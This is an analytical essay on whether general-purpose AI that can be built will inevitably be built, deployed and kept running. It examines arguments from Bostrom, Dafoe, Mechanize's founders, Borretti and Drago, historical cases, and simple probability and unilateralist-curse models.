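# Whether any AI that can be built will be built and kept running

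## The claim and its five steps

Many people who build artificial intelligence, and many who fear it, predict that if people can build a general-purpose AI, somebody will build it, it will go into use, and nobody will turn it off. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people do, but sometimes they mean superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Some run AI companies and look forward to the result, while others expect it to end in human extinction. Their opponents reply that such a machine is impossible, that governments can forbid it, or that its owners can always switch it off.

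In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish people who hold that AI will inevitably transform society from those who hold only that it probably will. They place the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in the first group, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the second. Evidence can make AGI likely without coming close to showing that nothing could prevent it.

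Either way, the forecast combines several claims. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out a related argument, about the arrival of superintelligence, as a series of premises. He remarks that this lets a reader see what an opponent has to deny and what follows from denying it. The inevitability claim breaks into five steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones.

1. Feasibility: people can build it. This is false if general intelligence is beyond any machine, the thesis of *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which holds that AGI is impossible and not merely distant.
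2. Motive: some actor with the means wants to build it. This is false if everyone able to build it would rather not have it, which the essayist Fernando Borretti, in *On Inevitability* (2026), thinks possible even for the United States and China once both understand the danger.
3. No effective barrier: nothing stops every such actor. This is false if laws, treaties or some disaster stop all of them, and advocates of regulation expect that laws and treaties could.
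4. Deployment: someone puts it to use. This is false if the builder locks the system away or regulators refuse to let anyone use it, as advocates of regulation hope they would with a dangerous one.
5. Persistence: someone keeps it running. This is false if owners, regulators or courts withdraw it and nobody starts it again, which is what people who count on shutdown expect.

OpenAI once wrote that last expectation into its contracts with investors such as Microsoft. The contracts gave the board the right to shut the technology down at any time, according to a New York Times profile of Altman by Cade Metz that the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted.

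Arguments for inevitability often stop before the last two steps. Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". The defeaters are disasters and active prevention, which are barriers, and disinclination, which is a lack of motive. He does not address in this argument whether anyone would keep the machine running. Forecasters also disagree about deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists diffusion, the spread of AI into use, as one of three questions that divide them, along with capability and the speed of takeoff.

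### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The eventual reading is that AGI will come at some point, however far off. The dated reading is that it will come within a stated number of years. Borretti coined "n-inevitable" for this, so someone might believe AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable. The conditional reading is that AGI will come unless somebody acts to prevent it.

The eventual reading is the easiest to defend, because given enough time almost anything happens. Borretti points out that human extinction is inevitable in this sense too, if only because of thermodynamics. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. It also sets no date, so it allows for long delays. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s,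 and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites this as an example of the conjecture coming true, and adds in a note that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. If so, the machine was feasible for more than 160 years before anyone finished it.

Some people make the mistake of arguing for the eventual reading and then acting on the dated one. Their premises typically don't depend on a date: brains are physical systems, evolution produces clumsy designs, and in the long run fast, cheap intelligence outcompetes slow, expensive intelligence. One can fairly conclude from these premises that humans will not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, but it does not follow that we should build their successor today. Borretti compares that inference to reasoning that since one will die someday, one might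 as well die now.

The argument gives no rate, and people who supplied one have a mixed record. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal output in the 1900s, expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount. The statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 but later dropped the estimate. Chalmers, who reports both of these predictions, settled for "within centuries" and in 2010 put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. The missed dates don't refute the claim that such AI will be built eventually, because no missed date could, and they don't show that forecasts of an early date are wrong now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, wrote in *The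 Problem* (2024) that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. That forecast about n has to rest on evidence about current AI.

The conditional reading has a different weakness. If "unless somebody prevents it" covers every reason AGI might not arrive, the claim is empty, because it means only that AGI will arrive unless it doesn't. Chalmers avoids this by restricting defeaters to things that keep intelligent beings from exercising a capacity they have. The argument can therefore still fail if they never acquire the capacity.

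### A kind of capability, or a particular system

Read literally, the claim that any AI that can be built will be built is false. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, but any civilization has finite matter and time. Sandberg therefore concludes that there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever make. A device with 300 parts, each of one of two types, already has 2³⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

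Sandberg calls this complaint uninteresting, and it is, since nobody campaigns for or against a random arrangement of parts. The serious claim is about significant capabilities, such as flight or general intelligence. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, distinguishes a capability from a particular product in Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*: "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone was not." The telephone did not depend on Bell's version either. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* reports that, besides Bell's rival Gray, at least three other people had made working models years earlier.

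Restating the claim in terms of capabilities rather than systems rescues it but also weakens it. Sandberg's version requires only that an advanced civilization could achieve a missing capability if it needed or wanted to, so a civilization that knew how to build a superintelligence but never did would satisfy it. Sandberg's further point removes much of this weakness, because the wish need not be shared by the whole civilization and one small group may have it.

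The distinction also changes what counts as turning an AI off. A company that replaces one model with a stronger one has ended a particular system but kept the capability in use. The persistence step fails, in the sense that matters to either camp, only if no system of that kind is kept running.

### The arithmetic of the chain

If each step has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold, then the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. That is a reason to call the conclusion "more likely than not" rather than "inevitable".

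If the five steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998, for the whole to reach 0.99. That allows one chance in 500 of failure at each step. Better-than-even odds require only about 0.87 per step. If four steps have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.7, the product is 0.67, so a single doubtful step is enough to defeat a claim of near certainty.

These numbers are illustrations, and they are easy to misuse. Anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into more steps and giving each a modest-sounding probability. Estimating each step "given that the earlier ones hold" prevents some of this. For example, if a company has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a system and no government has stopped it, the chance that the company uses the system is probably well above 0.9.

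The barrier step deserves separate treatment because it is a claim about every able actor in every year. A barrier fails if even one actor succeeds, so more actors and more years raise the probability of "no effective barrier", possibly close to 1. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replies to Amy that preventing such an AI would require everyone who could and would build it to somehow end up not building it. But the number of actors is an empirical question. Borretti counts two frontier companies, both in one city, and only two countries in the race, and asks how something so centralized can be inevitable. The company count looks low to imitators and their investors, but even a dozen developers would be few enough for governments to find.

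Time has a less obvious effect on persistence. Each year gives an owner or a court another chance to withdraw a particular system. But if the claim is only that someone runs a system of that kind, having more operators makes it more likely to be true, just as having more builders does for the barrier step.

### Oppenheimer, Altman and Joy

In the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, Altman had dinner with Metz and compared the company to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Paraphrasing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work, Altman said, "Technology happens because it is possible." The article, as the NZ Herald printed it, does not identify the original remark. The closest wording is that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them", a line that Today in Science History, a collection of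 quotations, credits to the epigraph of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Oppenheimer's sentence is about discoveries and does not imply that anyone must build what a discovery makes possible.

Oppenheimer (1945) came closer to Altman's meaning in *Farewell, Los Alamos*, a speech to the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945. He told them they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and said, "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing." But he also listed ordinary motives, including fear that the enemy would get the bomb first and a belief that the bomb's development was most likely to end well in the United States. He then proposed an interim agreement between nations, with a joint atomic energy commission and a ban on making bombs. So Oppenheimer thought that the discovery could not be stopped but that nations could still decide whether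 to stockpile bombs. But the United Nations never adopted the 1946 American plan for international control, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, drew on that history in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Wired, April 2000). Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level machines by 2030 and saw great commercial pressure to build them, and so accepted the motive and, more or less, the feasibility. Joy nonetheless called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons. Joy admitted that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were far more commercial than weapons research, so enforcement would need inspection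 on an unprecedented scale, and companies would have to give up some secrecy and people some privacy. Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed the idea as unrealistic.

Joy's essay also contains an early argument that AI will be kept running. It quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who predicted that people would hand more and more decisions to machines because machines made better ones, until society was too complex to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning. The argument applies to machines that a society has come to depend on, so it gives no reason to expect that a system would be hard to withdraw in its first months of use.

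### Who uses the claim, and what follows for policy

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, use the claim to argue that opposition is pointless. Pessimists use it to explain why humanity would cause a disaster it could avoid by doing nothing. One person who answered Amy expects that rules backed by enough monitoring and force will not arrive in time, so their remaining hope is to make the AI care about everyone. Another person in the thread expects AGI within about three years but is confident that political coordination can avert the catastrophe. Someone can also be pessimistic about the result without accepting the inevitability claim. MIRI, for example, predicts catastrophe "if" developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, which leaves open the possibility that they won't.

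In Borretti's account, people respond to the same premise in different ways. An executive concludes that the company must build superintelligence first and build it right, while a security official concludes that the country must beat China. Safety researchers rush to have protections ready and rarely consider stopping the project. These responses can make the belief partly self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief creates pressure to gain a first-mover advantage, and an actor who is sure that a rival will build AGI has another reason to build it.

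Some critics think the leading companies encourage the belief. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and finds that both present AGI's arrival as historically inevitable. Neither essay describes a future with a slower pace or other institutions in charge. Barkett grants that a close reading of two texts cannot establish whether readers believed them. A company's stake in a forecast is also not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

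If the claim is true for a short n, whatever anyone does, efforts to prohibit AGI outright are wasted, though people could still influence who builds it and with what safeguards. Kelly concludes roughly the same about technology in general, arguing that prohibition does not work, so people should accept the direction and fight over the specifics. Sandberg favours speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it, since the order of arrival can matter even if everything arrives in the end. Neither position gives anyone a reason to hurry AGI itself. If only the eventual reading is true, a ban that holds for fifty years still delays AGI by fifty years. If AGI will come unless somebody prevents it, the policy conclusion is nearly the opposite of the accelerationists', because the outcome depends on whether anybody tries to prevent it.

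## Arguments that a possible technology will be built

Predictions that someone will build AGI usually rest on the more general belief that once people can make something useful, someone will make it. Bostrom defends a version of this belief by pointing to the persistence of research. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues from competition between societies, and the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, argue from the history of invention. All of them assume feasibility and argue mainly for the motive and barrier steps.

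### Commercial potential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, wrote of any feasible technology with great commercial promise that "it is probably impossible to prevent it from being developed". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If a feasible technology would make a lot of money, somebody will try to develop it.
2. Only a ban that nobody anywhere evades would prevent this.
3. As long as there are many independent states and surveillance is limited, no ban will be that tight, at least for a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories.
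4. Therefore, nobody can reliably prevent the development of such a technology.

Bostrom leaves the first premise unstated, but the argument needs it. People who repeat the conclusion tend to drop the third premise's qualifications, which matter a great deal for AI. Developers train frontier models on chips from enormous plants, and the most advanced of those plants depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, recounts that the United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China. Several people in the industry told him that the company's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he guesses that copying it might take well over a decade. So frontier AI currently belongs to the class of technologies that Bostrom set aside. It may not stay there. Nielsen also notes that tiny teams can often outperform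 a frontier system a few years after its release, so a ban that begins with a few giant companies would have to deal with smaller and smaller developers over time.

The argument also sets a very high standard for bans. Bostrom grants that an imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be enough, whereas a single release of self-replicating nanobots could end everything. The inevitability claim needs the strict standard because one builder is enough to make it true. Someone who only wants to delay dangerous systems can settle for less, and Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of such partial solutions. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Bostrom did not think that development was inevitable over short periods. In the same paper he considers a laboratory that has just built a nanotechnological assembler, a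 machine able to make almost any structure atom by atom. He recommends that states temporarily restrict its uses, monitor everyone, and if necessary use force against countries that refuse to join.

Nielsen's main objection concerns the phrase "commercial potential", which he thinks is "far from intrinsic to the technology". Opponents of nuclear power, for example, raised the cost of certain kinds of nuclear technology until developers abandoned them, even without a general ban. A defender of Bostrom can reply, as Nielsen anticipates, that those technologies therefore lacked large commercial potential. But if we measure potential after opponents have raised the cost, the principle is only that people develop technologies that stay profitable in spite of opposition, which nobody disputes. If we measure it beforehand, then opponents can destroy it, and the principle is false. Nielsen's case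 is weak on evidence, because hardly anyone explored the abandoned designs and nobody knows how much money they would have made. He offers the example only as a plausible one.

People who argue from profit that AI will be built often say that nobody can be expected to leave a trillion-dollar bill lying on the ground. One of Borretti's two replies in *On Inevitability* is that humans would not get the money, because a superintelligent economy would grow explosively without them as participants or beneficiaries. This reply probably weakens the argument less than it seems to, because it removes the profit motive only for those it convinces. A company that doubts the warning, or expects to profit for some years before anyone loses control, still has a reason to build.

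Borretti also replies that modern societies routinely forgo valuable things out of caution, including nuclear power and much ordinary housing, so they can surely regulate "building a god". This argument has some merit, although he overstates it when he calls nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, since China is building many reactors. Blocking superintelligence also means stopping everyone who could build it, including builders in countries that do not share the West's habits of regulation, whereas a city council that blocks a house has to stop only one builder on one site.

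### The completion conjecture

Seven years later Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, made a broader claim that does not depend on profit. He began cautiously: if technological development continues on a broad front, people should in the long run obtain most of the important basic capabilities that technology could give them. The technological completion conjecture is the bolder version, with "all" in place of "most". He restated it in 2014, including in the book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

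1. Scientific and technological development efforts will not effectively cease.
2. If they do not, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
3. General-purpose AI is possible, and it would provide such a capability.
4. Therefore, people will eventually obtain it.

"Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom supports the conjecture by arguing that leaving a line of research unfunded doesn't block a capability forever. People may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Dafoe made a similar argument about AI in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The basic ideas for training neural networks had little effect for a long time because computation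 cost too much. Dafoe thinks that if researchers had missed those ideas, someone would have found them once computation was cheap enough for any PhD student to experiment.

The condition in the first premise refers to science and technology as a whole. If states permanently forbid AGI while work on medicine, physics and ordinary software continues, development has not ceased, so the condition holds. But the capability is missing, so the conjecture is false. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in this way, or because some capability stays out of reach however long people work on it. Anyone who cites the conjecture against a ban on AI is therefore assuming that the ban will eventually fail. The falling cost of development is a decent reason to expect that, but only if it falls faster than enforcement improves, and Bostrom's 2002 paper lists surveillance among the technologies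 that would make regulation easier to enforce.

The condition can also fail if a catastrophe ends research. Bostrom recalls arguing that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, below 25 percent. Only disasters that happen before anyone builds AGI count against the argument's conclusion. If the chance of those alone were 25 percent, the conclusion could be at most 75 percent likely, well short of near certainty. But Bostrom's list includes disasters caused by superintelligence, which somebody would already have built, and other disasters might also come after AGI. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the 25 percent is left once these are excluded.

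Or humanity could choose to stop. Bostrom thinks that a lasting halt to technological development would face four difficulties:

- Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue.
- The halt would have to cover every country and every underground movement.
- It would have to survive for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- Whatever enforced it, such as mind control or total surveillance, must not itself transform the human condition.

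These conditions are hard to meet because he is asking what could hold humanity at a plateau permanently. A treaty that prevents AGI for eighty years has to meet only a weaker form of the second condition. Yet people quote his conclusion about permanent restraint as though it also applied to temporary restraint.

Bostrom acknowledges that the completion conjecture gives no dates. He asks those who doubt that a technology will arrive whether they doubt its feasibility or only its timing, and suggests they try the question with 50, 200 and 10,000 years. He also accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities forward, and even that the Industrial Revolution might not have happened if history were rerun. The conjecture does not cover deployment either. Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way "or even that it will be used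 at all". The conjecture therefore supports the first three steps of the inevitability claim, without a date, but not the last two.

### Competition between societies

A society might obtain a capability and decline to use it. In another, shorter chapter from 2009, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom writes that when a country adopted policies that stopped growth in the past, development continued elsewhere, and other countries eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform.

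Dafoe turned this idea into a theory. He is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and earlier he was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He developed the theory in a doctoral thesis and a 2015 paper, under the name military–economic adaptationism, as an answer to a quarrel among scholars. From the 1960s to the 1980s writers such as Langdon Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology as a force that carries humans along. The social constructivists who came after them studied particular inventions up close. They found people with competing ideas and interests, no "machine" in the room, and plenty of dead ends, and they came to treat technological determinism as a straw man. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this left the large patterns unexplained. Archaeologists, for example, generally find simpler societies the deeper they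 dig. What determinists lacked was a mechanism, and he proposed this one:

1. A new technology makes new ways of living possible, and each group can take it up or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings a military or economic advantage.
3. Every way of living needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so that group's gain puts pressure on the others.
4. The other groups adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to the group that did.
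5. Therefore, after enough time, most of the surviving societies use the technology, whatever their members would have preferred.

Critics of determinism have long said that technology opens a door but does not force people through it. Dafoe agrees, and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Competition can do this without war, because governments imagine losing to a rival and change course beforehand, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Dafoe uses a borrowed term for this, "vicarious selection". His example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Britain kept many small local power systems, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, until the Second World War made them too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid.

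Dafoe limits the theory to large scales and long periods because selection needs time and competitors. Military competition appears throughout a thousand-year history but rarely in the records of a single workshop or ministry. Scholars who work with small-scale evidence therefore tend to conclude that individuals and ideas decide things, while scholars of long-run trends tend towards determinism. Dafoe thinks each group has found something real, and compares them to people who study water, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples but the Moon explains the tide. His main historical case is Tokugawa Japan, which gave up firearms and held out for roughly two centuries before American steamships arrived in 1853. The case illustrates both the pressure and how long an island could ignore it. Because the theory allows for a delay of two hundred years, it can't be used to predict whether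 a particular government will permit superintelligence in the 2030s.

The mechanism is a theory of adoption, so where it applies, it covers deployment and persistence, which the completion conjecture doesn't. A society that switched off a useful system while its rivals kept theirs would fall behind. But the mechanism explains little about who builds the technology in the first place, because the pressure starts only once one group chooses to use it.

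The most serious objection is that the selecting force has weakened. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely does not set its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot and that a more global culture can change this level of selection. He replied that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still have great force in domestic politics. That is true, but it changes the theory somewhat, because governments that act mainly in anticipation of competition are responding to their beliefs about rivals, which can be wrong. Dafoe admits that someone could equally attribute this behaviour to the ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. Since both explanations fit the same behaviour, we cannot infer from it how much room there is for people to change their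 minds.

Selection also needs more than one competitor. In a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, no outsider could punish a refusal to build a technology. A treaty that bound every country able to build AGI would have the same effect for AI while it held. If Borretti is right that only the United States and China are in the race, only those two would have to sign at first, though others would have to join as development got cheaper.

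A further difficulty applies only to superintelligence. The mechanism favours technologies that give their users an advantage, but pessimists argue that a superintelligence would destroy its users along with everyone else. Dafoe's thesis allows for this, since he placed selection by the environment above military and economic selection. A society can win against its neighbours and still prove unsustainable. But this selection acts after the damage. If an AI brings its owners wealth for five years and ruin in the sixth, competition pushes others to adopt it during the first five.

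### The tech tree

Dafoe's theory allows for long refusals. The founders of Mechanize allow for much less. In October 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not keep from the valley floor. They write that we will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". Their argument has this form:

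1. Inventors usually find a technology soon after its prerequisites exist, and often several find it independently.
2. Isolated civilizations arrive at the same basic technologies, so there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.
3. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will in the long run be far more competitive than AI that assists them.
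5. Therefore, full automation is inevitable, and people can only hasten it or wait for others to do so.

One argument that a possible technology will be built is that different people have invented the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain a month later. An example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. One estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue, is that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020.

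Inventions made independently by two people, such as Hall and Héroult's process for making aluminium, are good evidence that progress rarely depends on one person. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. By the same reasoning, closing one AI company would achieve little. But Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium and nobody tried to stop them, so their case only shows how fast inventors succeed when they are willing and free. The motive and barrier steps address whether they will be both. A list of things invented twice also leaves out anything that people could have invented but never did.

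The convergence evidence has been harder to defend. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common in 1519 after more than 10,000 years apart, such as irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero and tax-collecting bureaucracies. They add that civilizations developed the wheel independently. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, although the Maya built paved causeways, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the llamas' backs.

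Historians may have a better explanation than either. For the inevitability claim, the relevant failure is in deployment, the step that Bostrom's conjecture leaves open, because Mesoamericans had the idea of the wheel but did not put it to practical use. It is less clear how much we can infer about AI from this case. The Aztecs faced no neighbour with carts until the Spanish arrived, whereas AI developers watch each other's releases closely, so a useful method is unlikely to go unused on one continent for centuries. This close contact also weakens the original argument, since there are no longer isolated civilizations whose agreement could count as independent evidence.

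Drago also says that the theory is unfalsifiable. If a society lacks some technology, a determinist can say that it needed more time, and if people leave a technology undeveloped, the determinist can say that it was never decisive. The charge is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues commit to a criterion, a quick and overwhelming advantage, and the theory could turn out wrong if we judge that advantage in advance. They apply the criterion to human cloning, an apparent counterexample, and argue that cloning would take many decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. That answer is reasonable, and so, up to a point, is their claim that people could restrain nuclear power because it had substitutes. However, they also say that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use but not forgo it entirely. Unless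 they set a maximum delay, no observation could count against that claim, even with the criterion.

The sharpest disagreement with Drago is about how much choices can change when a technology arrives. Drago thinks a few decisions brought general AI decades closer: Google published its paper on the transformer (the design behind today's language models), wealthy donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Dafoe's view of cheap computation suggests a smaller effect, because someone else would have tried the same things soon afterwards. He thinks many claims about the lasting effects of early choices in technology are overstated. No one can test which view is right, but even a ten-year shift would matter to anyone deciding now whether to support a treaty, and "roughly the same order" is too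 vague to rule one out.

Drago's more constructive example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years while it was uneconomic, until it could compete with fossil fuels. This is the reverse of Nielsen's point, because it shows that people can create commercial potential as well as destroy it. It does not show that they can keep a strong competitor off the market, since people still burned coal while they subsidised solar panels.

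Ilija Lichkovski objects that single events matter too much for history to converge. According to *Human agency at stake*, a reply by a colleague, he holds that a power law governs the course of history, so that a few events and people account for most of what happens and technological paths diverge. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is an obvious example. In September 1983 he judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. If he had judged otherwise, people might well not be building advanced AI in 2026.

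Sensitivity to some events doesn't imply sensitivity in general, however. Dafoe notes that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within about a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. Petrov's case is mostly a reason to doubt that research will continue at all, which even Bostrom leaves open. It gives less reason to expect a world with healthy research laboratories but no AGI. The power law does suggest that a few decisions by governments or developers might greatly affect the timing of AGI, particularly while so few organisations can work at the frontier.

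The remaining premise is that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Barnett and colleagues give the example of cleaning rooms. If human cleaners get better tools, every room still needs a person, but a thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. This holds if the robots are good enough and cheap enough. Drago argues that assistive AI can stay competitive for a long time by covering the weaknesses of autonomous systems, that people will pay heavily for tools that keep them employed, and that a shortage of talent gives researchers leverage. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and then another half billion after a refusal. These points could slow full automation but don't really refute the premise, and Drago himself worries that assistive AI may lose its market once enough people are out of work. A bigger problem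 is that a competitive technology can still be illegal. Barnett and colleagues therefore also need their claim that prevention fails to conclude that full automation is inevitable. They base that claim on past technologies, and few informed people expected any of those to kill everyone.

### The claim as a political act

Fisher and Severini treat disagreements over AI forecasts as disagreements about history, and the arguments above support this view. Drago and the founders of Mechanize disagree about what the Aztecs and the energy industry show about human control, though they mostly agree about what current models can do. Such a dispute has political consequences whoever is right, because people who think they have no choice will not try to make one. Dotson (2015), in a journal of science and technology studies, called the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism well recognised.

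Critics have identified many people who stand to gain from the claim that a technology is inevitable. O'Sullivan accuses technology leaders of telling a story that would leave voters little to decide if people accepted it. Drago notes that Mechanize is recruiting, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. He calls belief in technological inevitability "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. He chose the name because the belief lets people speed up a harmful technology and feel blameless. He adds that Calvin preached and Marx wrote pamphlets even though each thought the outcome was settled, and that anyone who really believed in inevitability would not need to do anything.

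That last inference is wrong. Someone who is sure that a railway will reach the town may still work to bring it sooner, or buy shares in it. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation because they think it will bring cures for disease and great material abundance. But their excuse for individual developers is weaker than it looks. If I bring a technology forward by a year by joining a company, I am responsible for what happens in that year, even if the technology was certain to arrive eventually.

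Dafoe responds to a related complaint, that describing AGI as on its way deprives citizens of the chance to imagine alternatives. He answers that giving people a naive model of what is possible doesn't help them, and that they should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, not where the system will cancel it out. This is good advice if he is right about where that will happen, but if he is wrong, people who follow it will pass over some of the places where they could have succeeded.

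The belief that AGI will be built can help bring it about, and not only through the fear of rivals that Fisher and Severini describe. Investors who expect AGI put money into it, engineers who expect it join the companies, and opponents who expect it give up. But if these effects are large enough to decide the outcome, the outcome depended on what people believed and was not inevitable when it was first forecast. Critics who call the claim self-fulfilling therefore dispute that AGI is inevitable but accept that it will be built, at least if nothing changes. A forecast can also defeat itself, because a warning that AGI is close may lead to regulation that delays it, as the people who warn of extinction hope it will.

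The interests of the people who make or dispute this claim don't show whether it is true. Mechanize makes it and hopes to profit from automation, while some of those who agree that nothing will stop AGI expect it to kill them. Critics and commentators have interests too. Drago wants talented people to build other kinds of AI, and Dafoe works for a company that is developing AGI. A motive matters most when we have to take the speaker's word for something, such as an unpublished result or a private estimate of how soon a model will be ready. It matters much less when the premises are public. For example, anyone can check the dates of Hall's and Héroult's discoveries and see that those discoveries alone don't establish a conclusion about AI.

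## Mathematical models of races and of many developers

"If we don't build it, someone else will" can mean that with enough possible builders, at least one will go ahead. It can also mean that each builder goes ahead because it expects its rivals to. Probability theory helps analyze the first claim, and game theory the second.

### Many independent developers

If N actors can build AGI and each independently refrains with probability p, then all of them refrain with probability p^N, and at least one builds it with probability 1 − p^N. For p = 0.9, this is 19% with two actors, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. Raising p to 0.99 lowers the chance to 10% with ten actors, but it rises again to 63% with a hundred.

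*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that good intentions don't remove the problem. In its model, each of N agents wants to act only if the action serves the common good, but nobody knows the action's true value V. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. If V is −1, the action is harmful, but a single agent makes a large enough error to act anyway about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic agent in effect decides for everybody, which is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and it took only one of them, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two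 in 1859.

Agents can reduce the curse by voting. If five agents act only on a majority vote, at least three must be wrong at once for the harmful action to go ahead, and the chance of that falls from 58% to 3%. Agents who can't communicate can instead require a higher estimate of the action's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four agents should wait for an estimate of about 1, which in this example cuts the chance of the harmful action from 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that afflicts every group of agents. That is right, but the higher threshold works well only if nearly every agent adopts it. If one of the four ignores it, the chance rises to about 21%.

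The model fits AI imperfectly, because it assumes that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it. AI companies often say that it matters a lot who builds AGI. A developer might think that AGI is bad on balance and still build it to keep a worse developer from doing so first. This possibility is a reason to turn to models of races.

The assumption that actors decide independently is also doubtful. Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* that the people who can advance the frontier are so few that they keep moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies adopt the same methods at about the same time. People who share colleagues and evidence will probably agree on whether to be alarmed. Suppose ten actors follow one shared judgment half the time and decide independently the other half. With p = 0.9, the chance that somebody builds falls from 65% to 38%. If they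 always decide together, it is 10%, the same as for a single actor.

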